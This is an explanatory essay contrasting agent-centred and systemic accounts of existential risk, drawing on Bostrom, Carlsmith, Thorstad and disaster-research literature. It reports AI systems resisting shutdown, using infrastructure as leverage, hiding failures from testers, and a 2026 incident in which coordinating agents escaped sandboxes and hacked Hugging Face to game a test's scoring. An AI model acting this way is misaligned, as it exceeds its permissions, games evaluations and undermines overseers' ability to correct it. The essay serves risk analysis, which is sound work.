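# Systemic and agent-centred accounts of existential risk, and the place of infrastructure failure

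## What do "existential", "systemic" and "agent-centred" mean?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Researchers give two broad accounts of how this might happen. On the agent-centred account, catastrophe follows from the goals and actions of a capable agent. The usual candidate is a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than people at almost all cognitive tasks and pursues goals its makers did not intend. On the systemic account, catastrophe follows from the way people have connected the systems they depend on, such as electricity, finance and communications, so that harm that starts in one place spreads and grows, even if nobody intended it.

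Suppose the power fails across a continent and stays off for months. In an agent-centred account, an agent such as an AI system or a hostile government causes the blackout deliberately. An AI system, for example, gets into the computers that engineers use to run the grid, opens circuit breakers in several countries at once, and overloads large transformers until they burn out. It does this because a blackout serves its ends, perhaps by stopping the people who were about to shut it down. An investigator would ask what goal the system had, how it became so capable and who could have contained it.

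In a systemic account, the failure starts with an accident rather than an attack. On a hot afternoon, a heavily loaded power line sags into a tree and a safety relay disconnects it. The current shifts to neighbouring lines, which already run close to their limits because power companies trade across borders and keep little capacity idle. Those lines disconnect too. Mobile phone masts run on batteries for a few hours and then stop working, so engineers can't make the calls they need to restart the power stations. Each company had a sensible reason for what it built. Here the investigator would ask about safety margins, spare transformers and who depended on whom.

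Both explanations could be true of the same night. An attacker needs a grid in which a few well-chosen failures spread, and a grid like that may well fail without an attacker. People who favour the agent-centred account reply that a clever enough adversary would find another route if this grid held, while those who favour the systemic account reply that the next trigger might be a storm. Much of the dispute is about how bad the outcome could get, and the choice of terms matters to that question.

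### Existential risk, global catastrophe and collapse

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, he would class a stolen car as personal and endurable, and a genocide as local and terminal. He reserved "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, whose outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons does not qualify, and in his view neither does a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity could recover from either.

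Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the substance but made explicit that the damage has to reach all, or almost all, future generations. In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Both Bostrom and Ord use "humanity" to mean more than the biological species, since our descendants may differ from us a good deal.

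Bostrom justifies such a strict category by quoting a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the second prevents all future generations from existing. Bostrom's low estimate of the future lives lost is 10^16, which assumes that the planet stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people alive at a time. Anyone who gives little weight to people not yet born will find the category less compelling.

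"Potential" and "permanent" are slippery words, though. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is still possible, so on a literal reading humanity has lost no potential, and yet most people would want to call this an existential catastrophe. She prefers to work with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

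E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

where V is the value of humanity's future, E_C(V) is its expected value supposing that C happens, E_X(V) is its expected value supposing immediate, painless extinction, and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do for α and that 50% would also be reasonable.

Under this formula, whether a collapse counts as existential depends on the chance of recovery. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and today's expected value is 1, and assume, crudely, that a full recovery restores the 1 while a failure to recover leaves almost nothing. If the chance of recovery is r, a collapse reduces expected value by 1 − r, and it counts as existential when r is below 1 − α. That means a chance of recovery below 50% if α is 50%, or below 10% if α is 90%. Two people who agree on every fact about a collapse could therefore disagree about whether it is existential,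 because they use different values of α.

Global catastrophic risk is the wider category, covering any risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being worldwide. The usual threshold is the death of at least 10% of humanity, today more than 800 million people. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) helped to establish that figure in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, but it is a convention, and other writers use different thresholds. *Extinction of the human species* cites a proposal by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković under which ten million deaths (roughly one person in 800) or ten trillion dollars of damage would be enough. The financial threshold is particularly relevant to infrastructure because a long blackout could ruin economies well before it killed a tenth of humanity.

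Few events in history have crossed the 10% line. HuffPost, covering the 2016 report, said the Black Death killed as many as one in six of the people then alive, while Ord says in the Future of Life Institute interview that it may have killed one in ten. He adds that Europe lost about a third of its people, yet its civilisation did not collapse. So even deaths on that scale do not determine whether a society collapses.

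Civilisational collapse means a lasting, worldwide loss of the institutions, infrastructure and knowledge that support present societies, and it may or may not be existential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists unrecoverable collapse as one of three kinds of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and unrecoverable dystopia. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a collapse is existential only if it is both global and irreversible, while a global collapse that people can reverse is only a global catastrophe. Bostrom adds that, since one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, anyone who proposes a permanent collapse must explain why they would not.

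| Term | What has to happen | When a continental power failure would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Catastrophic loss of life and well-being worldwide, with 10% of humanity dead as the usual anchor | The failure and its consequences kill more than 800 million people |
| Civilisational collapse | Institutions, infrastructure and knowledge disappear worldwide for a long time | Other continents fail as well, and rebuilding stalls |
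| Existential catastrophe | Humanity dies out, or permanently loses most of its potential | Nobody survives, or the survivors and their descendants never recover |

The terms mostly nest. A global collapse is a global catastrophe, and an unrecoverable collapse is also an existential catastrophe. But a permanent worldwide tyranny could destroy humanity's prospects without killing a tenth of the population, which is why the definition of global catastrophe mentions well-being and why 10% works better as a rough guide than as a strict threshold.

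Some critics think the top category does harm. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the threshold needlessly high and put historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser class. Bostrom did say that an endurable risk can be extremely horrible, and his definition includes fates short of extinction. Still, the objection is a fair point about attention, because in this vocabulary a disaster that kills a billion people and then ends counts as the smaller problem.

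### What turns an event into a disaster

In 2002 Bostrom left solar flares off his list of sudden ways humanity could end because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. Solar storms illustrate three terms from disaster research. An eruption on the Sun throws charged matter at the Earth and disturbs its magnetic field, and the changing field drives unwanted currents through long power lines into transformers. The hazard is the event that starts the harm, in this case the storm. Exposure is the people and assets the storm can reach, including the power lines, the transformers and the towns that depend on them. Vulnerability is whatever determines how much damage follows, such as a shortage of spare transformers or a hospital with only two days of diesel.

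In 1859 a very large solar storm disrupted telegraph lines across Europe and North America, but most people's food and water supplies continued as before. The same storm could do more harm today because those supplies now depend on electricity. Disaster researchers often write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The multiplication shouldn't be taken literally, but the formula shows that risk can grow while the hazard stays the same. Bostrom may well be right about the flare taken alone, but the systemic reply is that a flare's effects always depend on the society it hits. This doesn't make a flare an existential risk, but it does mean that a list of hazards is an incomplete guide to danger.

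Failures can multiply in two ways. In a cascade, one part's failure causes others to fail, as when power lines overload one after another. In a common-mode failure, several parts fail together because they share a weakness, as when a storm burns out fifty transformers of the same design. Spare capacity on a neighbouring line helps against a cascade but does little if that line has the same flaw. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a disturbance, keep essential functions going and recover. A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without being one itself. A society's loss of much of its resilience may be a risk factor.

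Since 2001, American law has used the policy term "critical infrastructure" for systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Examples include power grids, water supply, payment systems and telephone networks. Many of these are also complex adaptive systems, meaning that their large-scale patterns arise from many parts that respond to one another and change what they do. An electricity market is complex because traders, operators and customers all adjust to what the others did the day before, whereas a jet engine is only complicated, since an engineer can predict its behaviour from its components. In complex systems, small changes can have large effects, and large changes sometimes have hardly any.

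### Three meanings of "systemic"

Economists worried about systemic risk long before anyone applied the phrase to AI. In finance, it means the danger that a whole market or banking system fails, rather than a single firm. Suppose Bank A fails owing 12 million and repays nothing, and every other bank has 5 million of capital to absorb losses. If A owed it all to one bank, that bank fails too, but if A owed 3 million to each of four banks, all four survive. If A owed 24 million instead, a single lender would still be the only other bank to fail, whereas four equal lenders would each lose 6 million and all fail. Whether more connections make a banking system safer therefore depends on how large the losses are.

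Writers on technology and war often use "systemic", or "structural", for harm that comes from incentives no actor chose. Bostrom described a version of this in 2002, in which two rivals with advanced nanotechnology might each have overwhelming reason to build more weapons, and then to strike first, although both would prefer peace. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord similarly notes that if one country holds back on technology, others may run ahead and produce a similar amount of risk. Systemic harm in this sense doesn't require a failure to spread through a network. The people involved remain responsible for what they do, but removing any one of them would change little.

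Under the EU AI Act of 2024, "systemic risk" has another meaning. It is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This definition does not match the contrast between agents and systems. It excludes a grid failure that does not involve advanced AI. The code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 also lists loss of control over a model, a clearly agent-centred worry, among the systemic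 risks.

From here on, "systemic" has the same meaning as in finance, but extended to energy, communications and the other systems people depend on. Incentives are treated as one explanation of how those systems became fragile. "Systemic" has its legal meaning only in discussions of the AI Act itself.

### Where the two framings came from

The agent-centred framing developed alongside the idea of superintelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. Bostrom included "badly programmed superintelligence" in his 2002 list of existential risks. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He ranked this fourth among the sudden routes to extinction, behind the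 misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. The list also includes other kinds of agent, such as the malicious owner of nanobots and the tyrant with an engineered virus. By 2013 Bostrom was naming machine intelligence among the technologies that seemed to carry significant existential risk, and in 2014 he published a book on the subject, *Superintelligence*.

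The systemic framing draws on several fields, few of which were concerned with human extinction. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small faults will sometimes combine into disaster wherever the parts of a plant interact in complex ways and leave operators little slack. Disaster researchers had been arguing since the 1970s that the death toll of an earthquake or a flood depends heavily on poverty and bad building. Economists contributed models of contagion between banks, which reached a much larger audience through the crisis of 2008. Researchers on global catastrophe were rather slow to take up these ideas. The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact* lists "Global System Collapse" and "Artificial Intelligence" separately, which leaves no obvious place for an AI that weakens a financial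 system without trying to seize power. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has since accounted for such cases by proposing an "accumulative" hypothesis about AI catastrophe alongside the familiar "decisive" one.

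## How does the agent-centred account say that catastrophe happens?

In the agent-centred account, catastrophe happens when an AI system acquires a goal that its makers did not intend, seeks power because power helps with almost any goal, and is capable enough to take control away from people permanently. The argument rests on two claims about goals and one about how engineers train AI systems. Critics accept some of this, but they mainly doubt whether an AI system would seek anywhere near that much power.

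### Goals, power and training

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he defends in *Superintelligence*, is that a mind of almost any ability could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives the example of an AI system built to lose at chess. As its intelligence grows, it gets better at losing. It doesn't start to prefer winning, or reducing poverty, even after it learns what people mean by "good". The thesis only concerns what is possible, and Carlsmith grants that intelligence and good aims might tend to go together in practice. Even a sceptic writing at Econlib (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

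Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch them off. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) divides Bostrom's version into the claim that power would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals and the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore probably seek power.

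Thorstad thinks the inference is weak, because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An existential catastrophe would also require many agents to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad calls this "catastrophic goal pursuit" and argues that the leading arguments don't establish it.

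Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to formalise the idea mathematically. They treated power as the ability to reach valuable states, and aimed to show that, in a certain sense, most reward functions (the scoring rules an AI system learns from) favour keeping options open. Shutdown leaves an agent with few options, so the agent would tend to avoid it. Thorstad argues that this also falls short of catastrophic goal pursuit. He seems right, since an agent can keep its own options open without taking away everyone else's.

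An AI system can end up with a bad goal because engineers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered, learned to put a bucket over its head. A goal can also fit the training environment and fail elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests in places where keys were plentiful. Testing may not reveal the problem. Carlsmith points out that if engineers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect.

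Thorstad objects that these are small errors in simple systems. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. The argument only works if the agent gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or values something else enough to outweigh it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons.

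That answer is good evidence that language models don't take instructions as literally as Russell's machine, but weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do with real power, because Carlsmith's chess player could also explain what "good" means. Neither side has an example of a system capable enough to settle the question.

### Why malice is not a premise

None of these steps requires an AI to hate anyone. Carlsmith says that an AI might harm people simply because doing so is useful, if they threaten its objectives or compete with it for resources. The LessWrong forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* repeats a well-known remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an AI could kill people without feeling anything about them, simply because it had another use for the matter in their bodies. Similarly, a company that dams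 a valley may flood farmers' fields without having anything against the farmers.

"Malicious superintelligence" is therefore the wrong description of this view. The mistake matters in practice because someone who expects malice will look for hostility and be reassured when an AI is polite. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn against assuming an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice.

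Some people use AI maliciously. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (2026) lists four threats: bioterrorism, cyberattacks, weapons and influence campaigns. In most of its examples, people supply the harmful aim. In one, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers used swarms of AI agents against about 50 organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure. Anthropic, which makes the model they used, banned their accounts. Bans can work against malicious customers, but they wouldn't help much if the harmful goal were the model's own.

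### Carlsmith's numbers and Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or political strategy. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

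| Premise | Carlsmith's probability (2021) | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, yet look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
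| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5% in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave only the new total. He had never put much faith in the exact figure. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. A commenter on the EA Forum post about the report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, objected that 5% implied 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen, which seemed far too high to the commenter.

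The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but they are useful for locating disagreements. Thorstad mostly doubts the third and fourth premises. If the third premise had a probability of 4% instead of 40%, the overall probability would be 0.5%. If the third and fifth were both 90%, it would be 26%.

Yudkowsky and Soares are much closer to certainty. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Their main reason is that engineers grow AI systems more than they design them. During training, an automated process repeatedly makes small adjustments to billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good. AI Frontiers relays their comparison with a gardener, who can raise a plant with water, soil and sunlight while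 knowing hardly anything about DNA. The book also includes a story of how the disaster might unfold, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes they offer only as an example.

A reviewer in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The first two correspond roughly to the premises that Carlsmith put at 40% each. Much of the difference between his 5% estimate and the claim in the book's title therefore comes from how these two questions are judged, and nobody yet knows how to test those judgements well.

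### What infrastructure is for

The grid was a target in the continental blackout that opened the comparison between the two accounts. Carlsmith's list of things a power-seeking AI might do includes attacking people's food, water, air and energy. It also includes compromising banks, governments and the channels through which they share information, which would slow any response.

But an AI system also needs infrastructure. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that current systems run on electricity from power plants that people operate, and that people make many of the replacement parts. If everyone died tomorrow, the machines would probably stop too. A sceptic in Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* objects that if robots took over this work, yet more robots would have to mine and transport the materials for the robot factories. Carlsmith in effect answers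 that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time anyone builds such systems.

Infrastructure can also give an AI leverage. An AI that controls a port or a power grid can threaten to stop it, and people may hesitate to remove the AI if doing so would cut off their own supplies. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that people couldn't destroy them all without an extreme step such as shutting down the internet. An AI can also gain leverage without making threats. Carlsmith thinks its main route to power could be peaceful, for instance by selling goods and services that people come to rely on.

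As long as an AI needs a grid that people maintain, it has good reason to control the grid and little reason to wreck it. Causing a lasting blackout on purpose makes more sense for an AI that has secured its own supply of power and parts, or for one that plans badly. An AI is therefore less likely to attack the grid early in a takeover than the simplest version of the agent-centred account implies.

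### What an agent can do that a storm cannot

Carlsmith's central contrast is between nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading but isn't trying to spread, and a power-seeking AI, which would be trying to defeat the people who wanted to contain it. The difference is clearest after the first failure. When a storm has burned out a transformer, engineers can replace it without opposition. An agent could pretend to have given up, or wait until the engineers had nearly finished, attack the replacement, and interfere with the phones they use to coordinate.

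Defences work differently against an adaptive agent than against a natural hazard. Suppose a grid has two weak points, and a storm has a 2% chance of wrecking each of them in any year. Protecting one removes about half the danger. Now suppose an agent trying to black out the grid has an 80% chance of success through the first weak point and a 70% chance through the second. If engineers protect the first completely, the agent switches to the second, and its chance of success falls only to 70%. The danger from an adaptive agent depends on the best route still open to it. Past records are also less useful for predicting attacks, because an agent, unlike a storm, responds to what engineers have just repaired.

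This is the strongest reason to treat AI takeover as a separate kind of risk, but it has limits. Human attackers also adapt. Stuxnet's builders designed the computer worm to show operators normal readings while it damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. An AI would be a new problem only to the extent that it planned better, worked faster or operated in greater numbers than such attackers. Defenders adapt too, perhaps with AI systems of their own. An agent can exploit only the routes it knows about and can reach, and Carlsmith warns against confusing "better than human" with "arbitrarily capable".

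### What AI agents did in 2026

For years the best examples of misaligned AI came from simple games and thought experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without authorisation. OpenAI then let two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on a shared "message board" nobody had approved. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, says in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) used the board.

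METR found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

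According to noze, METR concluded that the agents broke into another company to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Their task was ordinary, and the break-in was a useful step towards a better score. This is a small-scale case of instrumental convergence, and it is evidence that the idea is not purely theoretical. But a better test score is far less than control over humanity, so Thorstad's "catastrophic" version remains unproven. The evidence about motives is also somewhat uncertain, because the investigators classed 7% of the transcripts they examined as spoofed.

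One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. In 2021, Carlsmith thought warning shots would help but doubted they would be enough, since noticing a problem doesn't solve it and competitors may press on anyway. He also expected more capable systems to get better at predicting which behaviour people would catch, so warnings might become rarer while the danger grew.

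Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on whether 700 agents acting together count as a single agent. He is concerned with whether people as a whole lose power, to one AI system or to many. He observes that chimpanzees have little say in the world even though no single person rules it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* makes the related point that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if their population and resources came to rival ours.

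It is less clear how much the word "agent" explains about the July attack itself. The group pooled what its members learned and worked towards a shared end for days, much as a company does. But about 500 of the 1,200 agents took no part in the attack. The LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes one that declined to join and quotes its reasoning that another agent's conduct was malicious. If the agents were copies of one model, they would also have shared its flaws. Their misbehaviour would then look partly like a common-mode failure, and the message board would have spread each discovery somewhat as a cascade spreads damage. The group adapted well enough to count as an adversary, but the systemic account also bears on how it formed.

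### El Louadi's objection

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects the prediction, developed from Good to Bostrom to Yudkowsky and Soares, of an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment. He argues that nobody had observed any of these by November 2025. He says that attempts at self-improvement levelled off after one or two cycles and that human researchers devised every major advance in AI design. Progress was also getting more expensive. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He concludes that the thesis works mainly as ideology, because it distracts people from surveillance, job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few firms.

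Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so yearly gains have to shrink as models approach the top. El Louadi presents a smooth curve of AI progress as proof that no acceleration has occurred, but he calculated it from the growth in computing power and a formula that assumes smooth returns. The curve could hardly have shown a sudden jump caused by AI systems improving themselves.

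The best reply, though, is that the argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith says that serious risks could arise without one, and without any AI system improving itself. His premises require capable systems that plan and understand the uses of power. In 2025 El Louadi denied that anyone had seen autonomous strategic awareness, but his denial is harder to maintain after the attack on Hugging Face. He also concedes that his data can't rule out later acceleration.

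El Louadi's charge of distraction is somewhat persuasive about public attention, but it doesn't show that any premise of the agent-centred account is false. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, because he himself says they favour moratoriums, which would cost the dominant firms a lot.

His claim that measured rates of catastrophic failure have fallen sharply every year, for which he gives no figures, is harder for believers to answer. Carlsmith's reasoning allows for such a fall even if alignment is not improving, because cleverer systems would hide their failures. But if fewer failures can mean either safety or concealment, it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the theory. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* discusses an essay in which critics of Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint. One way to tell safety from concealment would be to read a system's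 goals from its internal workings instead of its behaviour, but even Thorstad, who doubts the argument, accepts that current systems remain difficult to interpret.

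## How could a catastrophe come from connected systems rather than one cause?

On the systemic account, an ordinary storm, bad harvest or bank failure could start a global catastrophe if the systems it reached were already weak enough. Its supporters explain well how connections between systems can make a disaster worse, but they have found it harder to show that such a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, or to say what evidence would prove them wrong.

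### One global system

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this account in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*. They define the "global system" as the worldwide web of economic, social, political and cultural relations, including the people in it and the materials they extract and move around. Their main claim is that this system mediates almost all global catastrophic risk, meaning that it affects how many people a hazard kills. A huge volcanic eruption, for example, would kill people nearby with ash and heat, but many more might starve if dimmed sunlight ruined harvests and governments failed to share the remaining food. The exception they give is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical physical event that would destroy everything however well people had prepared.

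This claim is plausible but limited, because it describes how a hazard comes to kill people without specifying the hazard. A hostile superintelligence would probably also have to act through food, power and financial systems, so a reader could accept the claim and still think AI is the greatest danger. Because hazards are only part of the danger, Arnscheidt and colleagues prefer to speak of one global catastrophic risk with many contributors. They avoid the term "existential risk" because deciding which outcomes are as bad as extinction requires value judgements.

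Arnscheidt and colleagues divide the system's contributions into hazards, amplification, vulnerability and latent risk. Some hazards, like asteroids, come from outside the system, but people create many of the worst ones, including climate change and nuclear weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Arnscheidt and colleagues hold these agents responsible, but add that they operate in systems that reward what they do. For example, if one oil company stops drilling, its competitors can sell to its customers.

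Amplification occurs when a hazard leads to much more harm than its direct impact. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal, and the delays cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Arnscheidt and colleagues think vulnerability is growing because people are more connected, rely on fewer kinds of crops and institutions, and depend more on advanced technology. For instance, annual air passenger numbers doubled from two billion to four billion between 2000 and 2019, which gives a new virus more ways to spread.

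Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. Suppose governments cool the planet by using aircraft to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The danger stays hidden while the flights continue. If a war grounds the aircraft, the suppressed warming returns very quickly, when people are least able to cope with it.

### Feedback, tipping and lost resilience

Food prices show how a system can absorb a shock or amplify it. When a harvest fails and grain becomes expensive, farmers elsewhere plant more, which brings the price down again. A response like this, which reduces the change that caused it, is a stabilising feedback. But governments may also restrict exports to protect their own people, which raises the world price and gives other governments a reason to do the same. This feedback is destabilising because it adds to the original price rise.

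Arnscheidt and colleagues picture the global system as a ball in a valley. The slopes represent stabilising feedbacks, which return the ball to the bottom after a small push. A harder push can send it over a ridge, and destabilising feedbacks then carry it down into another valley, which might represent a collapsed society. The ridge is a tipping point, where a small extra change has a large, abrupt effect that sustains itself and is hard to reverse. When the system loses resilience, the valley becomes shallower, and a push that the system once absorbed can now send the ball over the ridge.

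They admit that the picture is vastly oversimplified and that amplification doesn't need a tipping point. For example, the *Ever Given*'s blockage of the Suez Canal was expensive, but trade recovered once crews had freed the ship. Anyone who predicts a global catastrophe therefore has to explain why the damage would continue after the original cause had gone.

### Could a small shock be enough?

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object that studies of existential risk usually describe a single origin and a direct path to harm. The "boring apocalypses" they describe are slower and have more tangled causes. They start from the formula hazard × vulnerability × exposure and ask what happens if the hazard is small but one of the other factors is very large. They accept that a collapse needs a trigger, but argue that a minor shock, or a series of shocks too small for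 anyone to notice, could be enough.

They classify vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the constant need for food and air. Others result from omission, as when nobody builds a warning system for the largest volcanoes, or from negligence, as when farmers across the world depend on the same few crops. People also maintain some vulnerabilities on purpose. A nuclear power that keeps its missiles ready to launch on a warning accepts a higher chance of accidental war in return for a stronger deterrent. Exposure can be deliberate too. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans and gave people incentives to return, although the city remained unsafe.

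This classification is useful because it suggests who could address each weakness. The evidence that a small shock could end a civilisation is weaker. Liu and colleagues rely largely on historians of fallen civilisations, one of whom compares them to a sandcastle that a single grain brings down. Those civilisations were regional, and people elsewhere carried on. Liu and colleagues reply that formerly separate societies have merged, so the next collapse could be worldwide. That is a reason to worry about how far a collapse would spread, but it doesn't show that a small shock could start one.

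*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) offers a good way to check such scenarios by asking which critical system fails, how the failure spreads worldwide, and why people don't prevent or limit it. In a large asteroid impact, food production fails, dust spreads the harm through the atmosphere, and people can't prevent it because they have no way to deflect the asteroid. If one of these parts is missing, the event may be a terrible disaster but not a global catastrophe. A regional crop failure, for example, falls far short of one unless something spreads it.

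The continental blackout seems to meet only part of this test. Electricity is clearly a critical system, and a shortage of spare transformers would be a failure to prepare. But no power line crosses the Atlantic, so something else would have to spread the failure to other continents, perhaps a banking panic or a collapse in trade. Avin and colleagues mention one possibility, a cyberattack that spreads at the speed of digital communication and shuts down health services, mines and power plants.

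Their method also identifies defences that work against several hazards. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could each block enough sunlight to cause mass starvation, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help against all of them. The method can distinguish cases that look alike, too. A pandemic that began because governments neglected animal disease might spread in the same way as one that began with a laboratory leak, but preventing each would require different policies.

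### Three patterns of crisis

In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) used the financial, energy and food crises of 2008–2009 to study how trouble in one system spreads to others. In Arnscheidt and colleagues' summary of the argument, the growing scale of human activity, greater connectivity and reduced diversity all make three patterns of crisis more likely.

The first pattern is the "long fuse big bang", in which pressure builds slowly until a small event releases it. For example, several dry seasons can dry out a forest so much that a single lightning strike starts a huge fire. The second pattern is "simultaneous stresses", in which several pressures weaken a system at the same time. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) explains the spread of COVID-19 in this way. People had more contact with animals, travelled quickly between continents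 and often relied on health services in poor condition. The third pattern is the "ramifying cascade", as when losses on risky American mortgages nearly brought down the world's banks.

Real crises often combine these patterns. The mortgage crisis was a cascade, and it also had a long fuse, because banks had spent years building dense connections and buying similar assets.

Some of the same researchers now use the word "polycrisis" for crises in several global systems that have become causally entangled in ways that significantly worsen humanity's prospects. A drought and a banking crisis in the same year qualify only if one makes the other worse or they share a cause. Lawrence and colleagues explain such links by separating stresses, which weaken systems over years or decades, from triggers, which turn the weakness into a crisis within seconds or weeks. One stress can weaken several systems,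 so their crises may arrive together even if none of them causes another.

Lawrence and colleagues warn against "trigger fixation", the habit of blaming a crisis on the last event before it. During Canada's record wildfire season in 2023, several leaders blamed lightning and unattended campfires and did not mention the changes in climate and land management that made the fires so destructive. The researchers think some trigger will almost inevitably arrive as long as the underlying stresses keep growing.

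### Why slack can disappear before anyone notices

In *The fragile world hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) proposes that technological development, if it continues indefinitely, will make systems so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

His starting point is simple arithmetic. Suppose a system needs all of its N parts, and part i has a probability F_i of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that the system fails is

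1 − (1 − F_1)(1 − F_2)…(1 − F_N)

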